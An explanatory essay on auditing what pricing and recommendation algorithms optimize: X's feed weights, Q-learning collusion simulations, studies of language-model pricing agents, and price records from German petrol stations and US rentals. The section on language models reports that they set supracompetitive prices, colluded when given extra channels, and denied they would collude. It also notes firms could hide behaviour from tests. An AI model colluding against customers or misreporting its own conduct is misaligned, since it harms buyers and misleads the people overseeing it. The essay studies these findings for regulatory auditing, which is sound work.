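# How regulators examine what pricing and recommendation algorithms optimize, and what this means for auditing frontier AI training objectives

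## What it means for an algorithm to optimize something, and why regulators ask

Companies leave many commercial decisions to algorithms, such as what rent to ask for an apartment, which hotel to list first, and which post a person sees next. Most of these systems work by optimization. Engineers choose a quantity, such as profit or the number of clicks, and the software searches for the price or ordering that makes it as large as possible (or as small as possible, for a quantity such as a count of errors). That quantity is the algorithm's *objective function*. Courts, competition authorities and platform regulators have repeatedly had to establish what a working system's objective function was, because a company's liability can depend on it. The same question now applies to the most capable AI models, which developers train partly by adjusting them to raise a numerical score.

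### Setting a price

Suppose a shop buys mugs at $4 each and sells them at a price *p*. From past sales, its pricing software estimates that it will sell 100 − 5*p* mugs a week, so every extra dollar costs it five sales. The owner sets the software to maximize weekly profit, which is price minus cost, times expected sales:

profit = (*p* − 4) × (100 − 5*p*)

| Price | Expected sales | Profit | Revenue |
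|---|---|---|---|
| $8 | 60 | $240 | $480 |
| $10 | 50 | $300 | $500 |
| $12 | 40 | $320 | $480 |
| $14 | 30 | $300 | $420 |

The software calculates a price of $12 from the objective, cost and sales estimate that people gave it. If the owner had chosen revenue as the objective, the same estimate would have led to a price of $10.

A *constraint* is a condition that the answer must meet, whatever the effect on the objective. If the owner insists on selling at least 50 mugs a week, software that maximizes profit also sets the price at $10. An outsider who sees only that price therefore cannot tell whether the shop maximizes revenue or maximizes profit subject to a sales minimum. Investigators constantly face this problem on a larger scale, because several objectives can fit the same behaviour.

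### Ranking a feed

A *recommender system* is software that selects and orders the items a user sees. Its designers may want to show people posts they will find worthwhile, but nobody can measure that directly, so the designers use a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that the system optimizes instead. The usual proxies are *engagement signals*, records of what users do, such as likes, comments and watch time. A model predicts how likely the user is to take each action on a post. A formula then multiplies each prediction by a *weight*, a number that sets how much that action counts, and adds up the results. *Choosing the Right Weights* (Milli, Pierson and Garg, 2023) cites leaked documents according to which TikTok's formula combined predicted likes, comments, plays and playing time in this way.

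Twitter, now X, published its recommendation algorithm's weights in 2023. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, wrote in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* that no major social media platform had done so before. Twitter had to publish the formula separately from the code it released, because engineers adjusted the formula too often to keep it there. Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* lists ten weights, including 0.5 for a like, 1 for a retweet, 13.5 for a reply, and 75 for a reply that the post's author then engages with. Negative feedback counts −74, and a report to the moderators −369.

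In a hypothetical example, post A is a provocation that few people like but some will argue with, and post B is a pleasant photograph.

| | Post A | Post B |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted chance of a like | 5% | 30% |
| Predicted chance of a retweet | 1% | 10% |
| Predicted chance of a reply | 3% | 1% |
| Score, reply weight 13.5 | 0.44 | 0.385 |
| Score, reply weight 5 | 0.185 | 0.30 |

With the 2023 weights, post A scores 0.5 × 0.05 + 1 × 0.01 + 13.5 × 0.03 = 0.44 and comes first. If the reply weight is lowered to 5, the photograph comes first. The two posts tie at a reply weight of 10.75. Only the value the platform assigns to a reply has changed, while the users and posts are the same. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, make the same distinction within X's system between predicting a reaction, which is forecasting, and deciding how much the reaction counts,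 which is a judgment the platform makes.

The weights multiply predicted probabilities, which readers of the published lists often miss. With a weight of −369, a predicted one-in-a-thousand chance that this viewer will report post A takes 0.369 off its score, which is still enough to drop it below post B. The weight does not mean that one report cancels 738 likes. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains, in discussing X's more recent code, that rare actions need large weights to have any influence.

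A reply weight of 5 was also X's actual figure as of August 2026. The 2023 weights had replaced those in an early version of the file, where a reply was worth 27 retweets (Messing, 2023, *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*). X released the code of a rebuilt feed in January 2026, and Elon Musk promised a new release every four weeks (PPC Land, 2026, *X's algorithm source code drops*). New weights followed in August. *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies* (Hutchinson, 2026) lists about 20 points for copying a post's link, 5 for a reply, a quote or a share by direct message, 4 for a follow, 1 for a repost and 0.5 for a like.

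The weighted sum is no longer the final score, if it ever was. In the August code that JOPR describes, X multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the user does not follow by 0.75, and cuts an author's second post in the same feed to 62.5% of its score. These adjustments work like soft constraints, because they limit the main objective's effect without changing the objective itself. The weights also change over time, so an auditor who asks for them has to specify a date. Mick, a user who reads each release with the help of an AI model, reported in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* that the weight on "not interested" went from −43.2 in August to −55.72 in December, in four steps, and that the weight on a like had risen to 0.708.

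The cut from 13.5 to 5 probably mattered little in practice. Li and Gao rebuilt the 2023 ranking system, calibrated a simulation on posts about the 2024 US election and put in the new weights. The order of posts hardly changed (a rank correlation of 0.995, where 1 means an identical order). They also tried 2,083 other sets of weights to see if any would narrow the advantage of posts that link to unreliable sites, and 74.3% of them widened it. Changing the shape of the formula worked better. When they scaled a post's score down unless the model predicted enough replies and quotes, the share of exposure going to unreliable sources fell by about 8% at a demanding threshold. These percentages deserve some caution because they come from a simulation without access to X's internal logs, but the results are a reason not to treat a list of weights as a description of what a feed does.

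### Purpose, code, behaviour, effect

People who argue about what an algorithm optimizes often mean different things. The *stated purpose* is what the company says the system is for. The *coded objective* is the formula, weights or reward that engineers used to build or run it. The *learned behaviour* is what the trained system does. A regulator may care about these only insofar as they affect people.

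Facebook's feed shows how much an algorithm's stated purpose, coded objective and behaviour can differ. In 2018 the company reorganized the feed around a metric whose name, Meaningful Social Interactions, expressed its stated purpose. The coded objective was a set of weights, which at one stage counted every emoji reaction, including the angry face, five times as much as a like. Internal evidence about the feed's behaviour, cited by Milli and colleagues, linked the heavy weight on anger to more misinformation, toxicity and low-quality content. According to leaked Facebook documents, European political parties also felt the 2018 change had forced them to post more negative content.

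An algorithm can also have effects that its formula doesn't mention. None of the ten weights from 2023 concerns politics. But Nature Asia's *X's algorithm may influence political attitudes* (2026) summarizes an experiment with nearly 5,000 X users in which switching on the algorithmic feed appeared to move people's political opinions in a conservative direction. The shift persisted after they went back to a chronological feed.

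Much of the gap between a purpose and a coded objective comes from the choice of proxy. Milli and colleagues call a behaviour *value-faithful* if users are much more likely to do it with an item they value, on reflection, than with one they value less. A like is more faithful than a click, since people click on many things they later regret. But in their model of two producers competing for one user's attention, likes can still deserve less weight than clicks if they are much harder to predict precisely. If producers do not try to game the ranking, the best weight for the user is proportional to a behaviour's value-faithfulness divided by the variance of the ranking algorithm's predictions of it.

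If likes have a faithfulness of 0.3 and a variance of 0.09, while clicks have 0.1 and 0.01, the ratios of faithfulness to variance are about 3.3 and 10. Clicks should then get three times the weight of likes, although they are the worse proxy, because the system can predict them much more reliably. An investigator therefore can't treat a heavy weight on a crude signal as proof that a company stopped caring what its users value, because there may be a statistical reason for it. But employees generally set these weights by hand, from experiments, user surveys and their own judgment, so there is a good chance that somebody wrote down the reasons.

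### Which laws raise the question

Competition law requires rival firms to set their prices independently. Maximizing profit is lawful and normal, so competition authorities often care less about an algorithm's objective than about its inputs, such as rivals' confidential data. Consumer protection authorities compare the stated purpose with the coded objective, and would object to a site that promises the best deals but ranks offers by commission. Advertising rules can also apply. Twitter's 2023 code multiplied the ranking scores of paying subscribers' posts, and Messing reports a suggestion that US regulators might therefore require the company to label those posts as ads. US anti-discrimination law distinguishes *disparate treatment*, where a decision-maker treats people differently because of race, sex or another protected characteristic, from *disparate impact*, where a neutral-looking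 rule burdens one group more without adequate justification. Investigators look at inputs and intentions when the concern is disparate treatment, but start from results when it is disparate impact.

Platform regulation starts with harm. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms with more than 45 million users in the Union to assess the systemic risks of their services, including their recommender systems. The Act's definition of a recommender system, quoted in *Auditing Recommender Systems* (Meßmer and Degeling, 2023), covers any wholly or partly automated system that suggests information to users or decides its order or prominence. Meßmer and Degeling add that a platform rarely has only one such system. YouTube has at least six features that recommend videos, so there is no single answer to what YouTube optimizes. AI regulation is the newest of these bodies of law and addresses optimization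 most directly. The EU AI Act expects developers of general-purpose models to document, among other things, what they designed the model to optimize for.

### Why an objective might be easier to examine than a motive

The fullest case for looking at objectives comes from discrimination law. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) starts from the difficulty courts have in establishing human motives. A manager who keeps rejecting women may lie about the reason, or may not know it, since a good deal of psychology suggests that people invent explanations for their choices after the fact. Statistics are of limited help. If a firm has hired ten people in five years and twenty qualifications might plausibly have mattered, comparing "similar" candidates won't show whether the firm discriminated.

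A hiring algorithm, they argue, can leave better evidence. "The algorithm" is really two programs. The *screener* gives each applicant a score. The *trainer* produces the screener, using a set of past cases, a list of permitted inputs and an outcome to predict. People choose all three, and they have to do so precisely enough for a machine to carry out their choices. A police chief can say that the department wants good officers, but whoever builds the trainer has to decide whether "good" means many arrests or a good rapport with the neighbourhood, and the two choices will produce different police forces.

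An investigator with access can do things that are impossible with a human manager. They can see which outcome the trainer predicts and ask whether it was a reasonable choice. They can change a single fact about an applicant and run the screener again. They can also repeat the training on the same data. If the firm's screener turns out much less accurate than the copy, they may suspect that somebody tampered with it.

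Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that their argument has conditions. Firms must keep the data and the code, which Kleinberg and colleagues want the law to require. The framework also applies only where the trainer, screener and data are fixed, stored objects. They name Google search and online ad placement as cases outside it, because such systems retrain so fast that nobody may be able to reconstruct their state on a given day. This exception is awkward because search rankings and feeds are among the systems regulators most want to understand.

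A deeper doubt is whether the objective determines the behaviour at all. Kleinberg and colleagues accept that nobody can tell what an algorithm will do by reading its code; one has to run it. But they also hold that once people have fixed the outcome, the inputs, the data and the training procedure, the screener follows more or less mechanically. This seems right for a hiring score that somebody has checked against new cases, but it depends heavily on the data. If the mug shop's software wrongly estimates that each extra dollar loses four sales a week instead of five, it will charge $14.50 and forecast a profit of $441, while the shop actually earns about $289. The objective function is still profit, so someone who inspected only that could not distinguish this shop from the one that charges $12.

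Narayanan argues in his Knight First Amendment Institute essay that two models trained on the same data with different algorithms will generally behave more alike than two models trained on different data with the same algorithm. Twitter could not release its trained models or its users' data without violating users' privacy, so outsiders could read the formula but could not run the system. Even a simple multiplier is hard to interpret. The 2023 code multiplied subscribers' scores by two to four, but their actual reach might have grown by less or more than that, because each extra viewer can produce reactions that feed back into the ranking.

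X's later system leaves still more to the trained model. The 2023 code had many separate services and hundreds of hand-made features, while Hello AI's *X just open-sourced its algorithm again. This time it's one model* describes the May 2026 version as essentially one large neural network with some supporting code. There is less code to read, and more of the system's behavior depends on numbers that the network learned from data. Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* questions whether publication will bring clarity, because it is uncertain what part X's AI model Grok plays in choosing posts.

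The coded objective is still useful evidence because it shows what a company chose to reward, which is often exactly what a court wants to know about the company. Finding out what the system does also requires tests of the running system, which Kleinberg and colleagues call for too. How far a system's behavior can depart from its coded objective is an empirical question. It is easiest to study in simulated markets, where researchers write the objective themselves and can observe whether sellers that only maximize their own profit end up colluding.

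## Simulations of pricing algorithms told only to maximize profit

A researcher who simulates a market knows each seller's costs, the exact demand and the competitive price, which an investigator of a real market can rarely be sure of. If the simulated prices come out too high, the researcher can return to an earlier point, change one thing and run the simulation again.

Most of these simulations build on *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020), in which two simple learning programs set prices for two competing firms. Each program was told only to maximize its own firm's profit. The programs could not communicate and started with no knowledge of the market, but they still settled on *supracompetitive* prices, meaning prices higher than independent competition would produce.

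### How Q-learning works

The programs used Q-learning, a trial-and-error method from 1989. A Q-learning program keeps a table in which each row is a situation, here the pair of prices the two firms charged in the last period, and each column is a price the program could charge now. Each cell holds a *Q-value*, an estimate of the profit the firm will earn from now on if it charges that price in that situation. Calvano and colleagues allowed 15 prices, so the table had 15 × 15 = 225 rows and 3,375 cells.

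Each period goes like this:

1. The program finds the row for last period's prices.
2. It usually charges the price with the highest Q-value in that row. Sometimes it picks a price at random instead, since it can only find out what a price earns by trying it. These random choices are frequent at first and gradually die away.
3. The firm makes its sales, and the program records the profit.
4. The program corrects the Q-value of the cell it has just used and leaves the rest of the table alone.

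The correction follows a fixed formula:

new Q-value = (1 − *α*) × old Q-value + *α* × (profit + *δ* × highest Q-value in the next row)

The *learning rate* α sets how far a single experience moves the estimate. The *discount factor* δ sets how much a profit counts if it comes one period later. In the main experiment α was 0.15 and δ was 0.95.

Suppose a firm has been earning 34 per period. With a discount factor of 0.95, earning 34 forever is worth 34 ÷ (1 − 0.95) = 680. The program's Q-value for a price cut is 690, so it cuts the price and earns 41. But the highest Q-value in the next state's row is only 670, so the new experience is worth 41 + 0.95 × 670 = 677.5. The updated Q-value for the cut is 0.85 × 690 + 0.15 × 677.5 ≈ 688.1, which is lower than before even though the cut raised profit that period. If this keeps happening, the Q-value will fall below 680 and the program will stop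 cutting its price.

The formula contains no term for the rival's profit or for keeping prices high. The rival's price matters only because it helps determine which row the program reads.

### The market and the profit-gain index

In the simulated market, both firms have costs of 1 per unit, and each customer buys from one of them or buys nothing. For every 100 potential customers, firm 1 sells

sales = 100 × e^((2 − *p*₁)/0.25) ÷ [e^((2 − *p*₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − *p*₂)/0.25) + 1]

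where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two prices. The 2 represents the products' quality, and the final 1 represents the option of buying nothing. The 0.25 measures how different the two products are. With a smaller number, customers would switch more readily to the cheaper one.

*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) reuses this market and gives the two benchmark prices as 1.47 and 1.92. At 1.47, neither firm can earn more by changing its own price alone. Economists call this the *Bertrand–Nash equilibrium* and treat it as the competitive outcome. A single owner of both firms would charge 1.92. The last row below, calculated from the demand formula, shows why two separate firms would struggle to keep their prices at 1.92.

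| Firm 1's price | Firm 2's price | Firm 1's profit | Firm 2's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.47 | 1.47 | 22.29 | 22.29 |
| 1.92 | 1.92 | 33.75 | 33.75 |
| 1.66 | 1.92 | about 41 | about 20 |

If firm 2 charges the monopoly price, firm 1 can make more money by undercutting it, at least until firm 2 reacts.

Calvano and colleagues measured where the programs ended up between the two benchmarks with an index they call the *profit gain*:

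Δ = (actual profit − competitive profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

The profit gain, Δ, is 0 under competition, where each firm earns 22.29, and 1 under perfect collusion, where each earns 33.75. If each firm earns 32.03, for example, Δ = (32.03 − 22.29) ÷ (33.75 − 22.29) = 9.74 ÷ 11.46 = 0.85, or 85%, which was the average in the main experiment. Across 10,000 combinations of the learning rate and the speed at which random exploration faded, the average ranged from 70% to 90%. The average fell to 64% with three firms and 56% with four.

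### Forcing a price cut

High prices alone are not evidence of collusion, since a badly trained program may charge too much because it has not learned that a lower price would earn more. Many economists use "collusion" only when firms keep prices high through a scheme of reward and punishment, in which a firm that cuts its price can expect a price war.

Calvano and colleagues tested for such a scheme. They took pairs of programs that had settled on a price, forced one firm's program to cut its price for a single period, and then let both return to their learned strategies. When both had been charging 1.78, the other program then cut its own price by about 13%, to roughly 1.54. Prices climbed back afterward, in most cases within five to seven periods. In more than 95% of cases, the forced cut reduced that firm's total profit.

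Two further checks support this finding. When the researchers removed the programs' memory of past prices, so that neither could respond to a cut, most of the profit gain disappeared. The gain also fell to 16% when they lowered the discount factor to 0.35, which made later profits count for little. Up to 12 percentage points of that 16% could be a rounding effect, because the competitive price was not exactly one of the 15 permitted prices. The programs were also close to doing the best they could against each other, usually giving up less than 0.5% of the achievable profit. The high prices in this experiment therefore came from successful profit maximization rather than a training failure, and the programs left "no trace whatever of concerted action", according to Calvano and colleagues.

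### Would it happen outside the laboratory?

The most obvious difficulty is how long the programs take to settle. In the middle of the range of settings, they needed an average of 850,000 periods, which is 97 years if a firm changes its price every hour and eight years if it does so every five minutes. Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022) examined the method's inner workings in a working paper, and the version of *Artificial Collusion* later published in *Management Science* concludes that Q-learning finds collusive strategies only on timescales irrelevant to a firm's objective. It adds that both firms have to commit to the same algorithm, with the same settings and permitted prices, and start it at the same moment, even though the first alternative pricing rule the researchers tried did better. Firms would probably have to agree to do all this, and regulators could then investigate them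 as an ordinary cartel.

Calvano and colleagues had anticipated part of this. They noted that profits begin to rise long before the programs settle, and that a firm could train its program in a simulation before using it. To test whether such training carries over, they split up the trained pairs and matched each program with one it had not trained with. The profit gain dropped from 85% to about 20%, then recovered in less than a tenth of the original learning time, though not quite to its earlier level. Training in advance therefore helps, but even a tenth of the original 850,000 periods is nearly ten years if prices are set hourly.

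According to *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024), most experiments use Q-learning, although there is no evidence that firms widely use it to set prices. The paper also reports that one study found no collusion once the programs explored enough.

### The same objective with a different learning rule

The Q-learning programs learned only about the price they had charged, which economists call *asynchronous* learning. A *synchronous* program also works out what the other prices would have earned. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithm Design, and Pricing* (Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, 2022) compared the two in a simple market and found that synchronous learning could lead to competitive prices and asynchronous learning to prices close to monopoly. An earlier paper by Asker and colleagues found the same contrast when the programs gave no weight to future profits.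 Punishment can't explain high prices in that case, because the threat of a later price war has no effect on a program that maximizes only current profit.

Calvano and colleagues replied in *Algorithmic Collusion* that these programs explored mechanically, and that asynchronous programs which explore at random do learn genuinely collusive strategies. Two identical programs that explore mechanically may, for example, always try the same price at the same time, so neither ever observes what undercutting would earn. Whether the collusion is genuine matters for economic theory, but in both cases customers overpay and the objective is the firm's own profit.

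*Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) goes further and proves that high prices can arise without threats or poor optimization. The proof uses *regret*, which is how much more a seller would have earned with a better pricing rule, given what happened. In the long run, a *no-regret* program earns about as much as the best single price would have. Such programs are a natural choice for a seller who doesn't know what competitors will do.

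A small example shows how prices can stay high without threats. Suppose customers pay up to $10 and buy one item a day from the cheaper of two sellers, who have no costs and charge whole dollars. Seller B tosses a coin every morning to decide whether to charge $4 or $10. Seller A's no-regret program will learn to charge $9. It then sells only on B's $10 days and earns $4.50 a day on average, whereas it would earn $3 a day by charging $3 and selling every day. Customers pay $6.50 on average, far above the near-zero price that competition would produce. B isn't threatening A, because B's prices don't depend on what A does. B earns $2 a day on average this way. If it had instead tried to undercut A by charging $8 every day, A's program would have learned to charge $7 and taken every sale.

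The general result of Arunachaleswaran and colleagues is that both sellers receive a fixed share of the monopoly revenue if the first uses any no-regret program and the second uses any policy that earns it at least as much as random pricing would. The share they could prove is small, but their numerical results suggest that prices reach at least 74% of the monopoly level. They also found that customers do better in the simpler version of the market, where the cheaper seller takes every sale, if both sellers use certain common no-regret programs, because the price then always converges to the competitive one.

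A ban on threats would therefore miss some of the harm. Economists disagree about whether "collusion" is the right word for a seller who tosses a coin. Some use it for any supracompetitive outcome that algorithms produce, as *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* does.

### Language models that set prices

The objection about time is much weaker for large language models, because developers train them before any shop uses them. Fish and colleagues report that Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace Xianyu have adopted generative AI pricing tools. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) cites Anthropic's blueprint for building shopping and merchant agents with its Claude models.

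Fish and colleagues put OpenAI's GPT-4 in charge of each of the two firms in the Calvano market. Each run lasted 300 periods. In every period, the model received its firm's cost, a price ceiling, up to 100 periods of past prices and its own firm's sales and profits. It also received the notes it had written for itself in the previous period. It did not receive the demand formula, and it could communicate with its competitor only through prices.

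All the instructions began with the same text, which made it the model's top priority to "set prices which maximize the user's profit in the long run". The researchers then added one of two endings. In the first, they told the model to explore different strategies but repeated that it "should not take actions which undermine profitability". In the second, they also encouraged exploration, including risky options, and reminded the model that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold".

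Both versions produced prices above the competitive level in 21 runs each. The version with the reminder about undercutting had an average price of 1.69 over the last 50 periods. The version that repeated the profit goal led to substantially higher prices, sometimes above the monopoly level, and to profits close to the maximum. The extra information in the reminder does not explain the gap, since models that had not received it answered correctly when asked whether lower prices usually increase sales.

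Fish and colleagues later tried a third version, which told GPT-4 to prefer earlier profits to later ones. In theory this should weaken collusion, but it made almost no difference. In February 2026 they repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2, a reasoning model OpenAI had released two months earlier, using the ending that repeats the profit goal. The profit gains in the last column are calculated from their average profits.

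| | Average price | Average profit | Profit gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive benchmark | 1.47 | 22.29 | 0% |
| GPT-4, reminder about undercutting | 1.69 | 28.62 | 55% |
| GPT-4, earlier profits preferred | 1.69 | 28.25 | 52% |
| GPT-5.2, profit goal repeated | 1.79 | 27.19 | 43% |
| Monopoly benchmark | 1.92 | 33.75 | 100% |

The newer model still overcharges, but on average it earns less from doing so than GPT-4 did with the same ending. Its median profit was 29.19 (a profit gain of 60%), higher than its mean, because a minority of poor runs pulled the average down. More capable models still set supracompetitive prices, but these figures do not show that they are getting better at it.

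The models' notes sometimes mention avoiding price wars, which may help explain their behavior. A language model's account of its reasoning can be misleading, so Fish and colleagues tested whether the notes had any effect. They restarted the runs from an early period, replaced the model's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and let it choose again. Prices rose by 0.039 on average, about 5% of the monopoly markup. Sentences about undercutting lowered prices by almost the same amount. The effect is small, and the researchers had also deleted the model's other notes, but the opposite price changes are consistent with the content of the notes affecting prices.

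The effect also appears in other companies' models and in other markets. A 2025 follow-up by Fish and colleagues found that models from the Claude and Gemini series also set prices above competitive levels, to varying degrees. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) reports that when language models chose how much of several goods to sell, they divided the market between them. In a 2026 experiment, Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, gave models ways to communicate besides prices, and according to Fish and colleagues the models used them to collude.

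The shop instructs the model to maximize profit, but developers had already trained it, first to predict text and then to give answers that people are satisfied with. Neither training objective mentions prices, and someone who read them and the shop's instruction in full would not learn that the models avoid price wars. Nobody has yet traced this behavior to anything particular in the models' training, and Fish and colleagues point out that it may even come from published documents about antitrust cases.

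Asking the model doesn't help much. When Fish and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether it would lead a seller into collusion, it said it would not.

### When a platform decides who sees the price

Online sellers often compete on marketplaces that run their own recommender systems. In *Algorithmic Collusion or Competition*, Xu, Lee and Tan (2023) added a recommender to the Calvano design. They estimated from real data how shoppers search and choose, let Q-learning programs set the sellers' prices, and varied only what the recommender maximized.

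In simulations by Xu and colleagues, a recommender that maximized the platform's revenue led to higher prices than a random display of products did. One that maximized the benefit to shoppers led to lower, non-collusive prices. When the researchers combined the two objectives, prices rose steadily as revenue was given more weight.

The recommender affects prices because it changes how much a seller earns by cutting them. If cheaper products get much more exposure, a seller's program will learn that price cuts are profitable. This also explains why, with the shopper-friendly recommender, showing more products sometimes left shoppers worse off, especially when the products differed a lot. A longer list gives shoppers more choice, but it also keeps expensive products in view, so their sellers lose less by keeping prices high.

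An investigator who examined only the sellers' software in these simulations would find the same profit-maximizing programs in the low-price market and the high-price one, because the difference comes from the marketplace's ranking code. A competition authority therefore has reason to ask a marketplace about its ranking objective even when the complaint is about its sellers' prices.

### What an inspector would have to examine

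These simulations show that the lawful aim of maximizing one's own profit can lead to either competitive or near-monopoly prices. The outcome depends on how the program learns and explores, which algorithm its rival uses, and sometimes a sentence in a prompt. A regulator who had only the objective function would learn very little about which prices to expect. The objective might still include an explicit instruction to match a rival's prices or punish discounts, but the programs above that reached high prices did so without one.

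Calvano and colleagues suggest that authorities could subpoena pricing algorithms and run them in a copy of the market under investigation. This is promising, but their rematching experiment shows that a program that colludes with its usual rival may price fairly competitively against an unfamiliar one, at least for a while. Inspectors would therefore need to obtain every important competitor's trained program and run them together. With language models, they would also need the exact prompt and the notes.

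Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, raise broader doubts about testing. Real pricing programs take in so much changing data that testers can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. A firm could also hide bad behaviour from the test, as Volkswagen did with its diesel emissions. Hartline and colleagues would prefer programs to log data while in use, so that a regulator can check statistically whether the programs' regret is low.

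Firms can't necessarily wait for regulators to settle on a method. Fish and colleagues quote Daniel Glad, a criminal enforcement official at the US Justice Department, who said in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance." But US law generally requires an agreement between competitors, so it is hard to apply to programs that arrive at high prices on their own.

These simulations do not establish that pricing algorithms have raised prices in any actual market. The simulated firms' costs never change, demand is constant in most runs, and each firm usually has one rival. Calvano and colleagues found collusion considerably weaker when a competitor entered and left at random. Profit gains fell below 60%, and the punishments were so mild that cutting prices was profitable in many cases. They did not model lasting changes in one firm's costs, which would make it hard for a rival's program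 to tell whether a price cut was an attempt to undercut it or a response to cheaper supplies. Real firms also have managers who can override the software, and they rarely disclose what software they use. To learn whether prices rose after sellers adopted such programs, researchers have examined price records for German petrol stations and American apartments.

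## What price records show about deployed pricing software

Since 2013, petrol stations in Germany have had to report every price change to a government office as it happens, so that apps can direct drivers to the cheapest pump. The reports also give economists a detailed price history of the whole market. When pricing software that learns from data became widely available to German stations in 2017, researchers could look for its effects without help from the stations or the software companies.

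### German petrol stations

The main study is *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024). Stations rarely announce what software they use, so the researchers inferred it from sudden changes in pricing habits. Clark and Ershov (2023), two members of the team, explain the method in a summary with the same title. The team tracked how often a station changed its price each day, how fast it reacted to rivals, and how strongly it responded to crude oil prices and local weather. For each of these four measures, they found the week of the sharpest change. If at least two of those weeks fell within four weeks of each other, they counted the station as having adopted pricing software.

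About 20% of stations met this test, and most of the changes came in the summer of 2017, when the software companies were advertising their products. The timing supports the method, but it could still wrongly count a station where a new manager changed two habits at once, or miss one that bought the software but didn't change its habits enough.

Comparing adopters with other stations would also mislead, because a well-run station may be more likely to buy software and better at pricing without it. The researchers therefore used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted as a sign that its head office supported the software, a decision that shouldn't depend on who manages any one station. Using only the adoption that this share predicts, they found that the software raised *margins*, the gap between the retail and wholesale price, by about 15%. The estimate holds only if the brands changed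 nothing else about their pricing at the same time.

Higher margins might just mean that the software forecasts demand well. To check this, Assad and colleagues looked at stations with no competitor in their postcode. Better forecasts should help such a station too, but it has nobody to collude with. Margins at these stations did not rise. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted the software, and then by almost 40% compared with markets where none did.

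These figures changed as the study developed. Assad's 2020 working paper gave 9% for adopters with competitors and 28% for two-station markets where both adopted. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021) used three pricing habits to identify adopters and counted about 30% of stations as such. Their draft kept the 9% but raised the two-station figure to 38%, or 3.2 cents a litre. The size of the effect depends on how adopters are identified, but the contrast between markets with and without competition remained in every revision.

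The 2021 draft also reports that margins did not begin to rise until about a year after both stations had adopted the software. This fits the simulations, in which programs needed a long time to learn to keep prices high. A program might also need a year to learn about its customers, but then stations without competitors should have gained too. In markets where both stations had adopted the software, a station also became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, which makes undercutting pointless. Its response to price rises didn't change.

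None of this shows whether the two stations were using the same program. Harrington (2024) says many German stations adopted software from a2i Systems, so in some markets one supplier may have been setting both prices. In others, separate programs may have learned to avoid competing. Clark and Ershov point out that regulators would need to respond differently to these two cases, and propose a census of the software stations use. They also say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any software company or petrol brand.

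A more recent study of the same records shows that margins can also rise for reasons other than pricing software. On 1 April 2026, a new German rule restricted when fuel stations may raise prices. According to DICE, a competition research institute in Düsseldorf, it replaced seven or eight price spikes a day with a single increase at midday. *Predictable Prices Higher Margins* (2026) compares the two weeks on either side of that date and finds that petrol margins rose by 5–6 cents a litre, with no significant effect for diesel. The rule change therefore raised petrol margins by more than the 2021 draft attributed to software in two-station markets.

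### Rent-setting software in American apartments

American landlords have used software that recommends rents since the early 2000s. The largest supplier, RealPage, sold YieldStar and bought its main competitor, Lease Rent Options (LRO), in December 2017. Calder-Wang and Kim (2026), in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, examined the effects on rents from 2005 to 2019. Their data cover the 50 largest metropolitan areas and, by 2019, include 37,216 buildings with 7.2 million apartments. They identified each management company's software from archived conference surveys, press releases and social media, rather than inferring it from prices as the German study did. By 2019, about a quarter of the buildings, with 34% of the apartments, used such software.

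The difficulty was again to separate coordination from good forecasting. Calder-Wang and Kim worked out what each would look like:

| | Better forecasting | Coordination |
|---|---|---|
| Users compared with non-users in a recession | Lower rents, fewer vacancies | Higher rents, more vacancies |
| Users compared with non-users in a boom | Higher rents, more vacancies | Higher rents, more vacancies |
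| Users in areas where more buildings have the software | Rents and occupancy move in the same direction | Rents rise, occupancy falls |

Data from a recession can distinguish between the two explanations in a way that data from a boom can't. From 2008 to 2010, buildings with the software charged less than similar buildings without it and had fewer vacancies, which is good evidence that it helped landlords respond to the market. In the recovery, buildings with the software charged more and had more vacancies than similar buildings without it.

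The comparison between neighbourhoods suggested coordination. Where more buildings used the same product, its users charged higher rents and had lower occupancy. The number of nearby buildings using the other product made no significant difference. But costs might also be higher in neighbourhoods where the software was popular, so Calder-Wang and Kim ran a more formal test using ten cities.

The test starts from how readily tenants leave. Calder-Wang and Kim estimate that a typical building loses about 3.26% of its demand if it alone raises its rent by 1%. Economists call this number the *elasticity* of demand (strictly −3.26, but the sign is left out here). A landlord maximizing the profit of one building sets

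(rent − cost) ÷ rent = 1 ÷ elasticity

At a rent of $1,500 and an elasticity of 3.26, the landlord's markup would be 1,500 ÷ 3.26 = $460, which implies a cost of $1,040. Software might instead set rents to maximize the combined profit of many buildings. Some tenants who leave one building will move to another in the group, so the group's elasticity is lower, say 3.1. The same $1,500 rent would then include a markup of $484 and imply a cost of $1,016.

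Each theory of how landlords behave therefore implies different costs, and the researchers can check which costs are more plausible. Having many similar buildings nearby should lower a landlord's markup, but it shouldn't affect the cost of running the building. If the costs implied by a theory vary with the number of similar buildings nearby, the theory is probably wrong.

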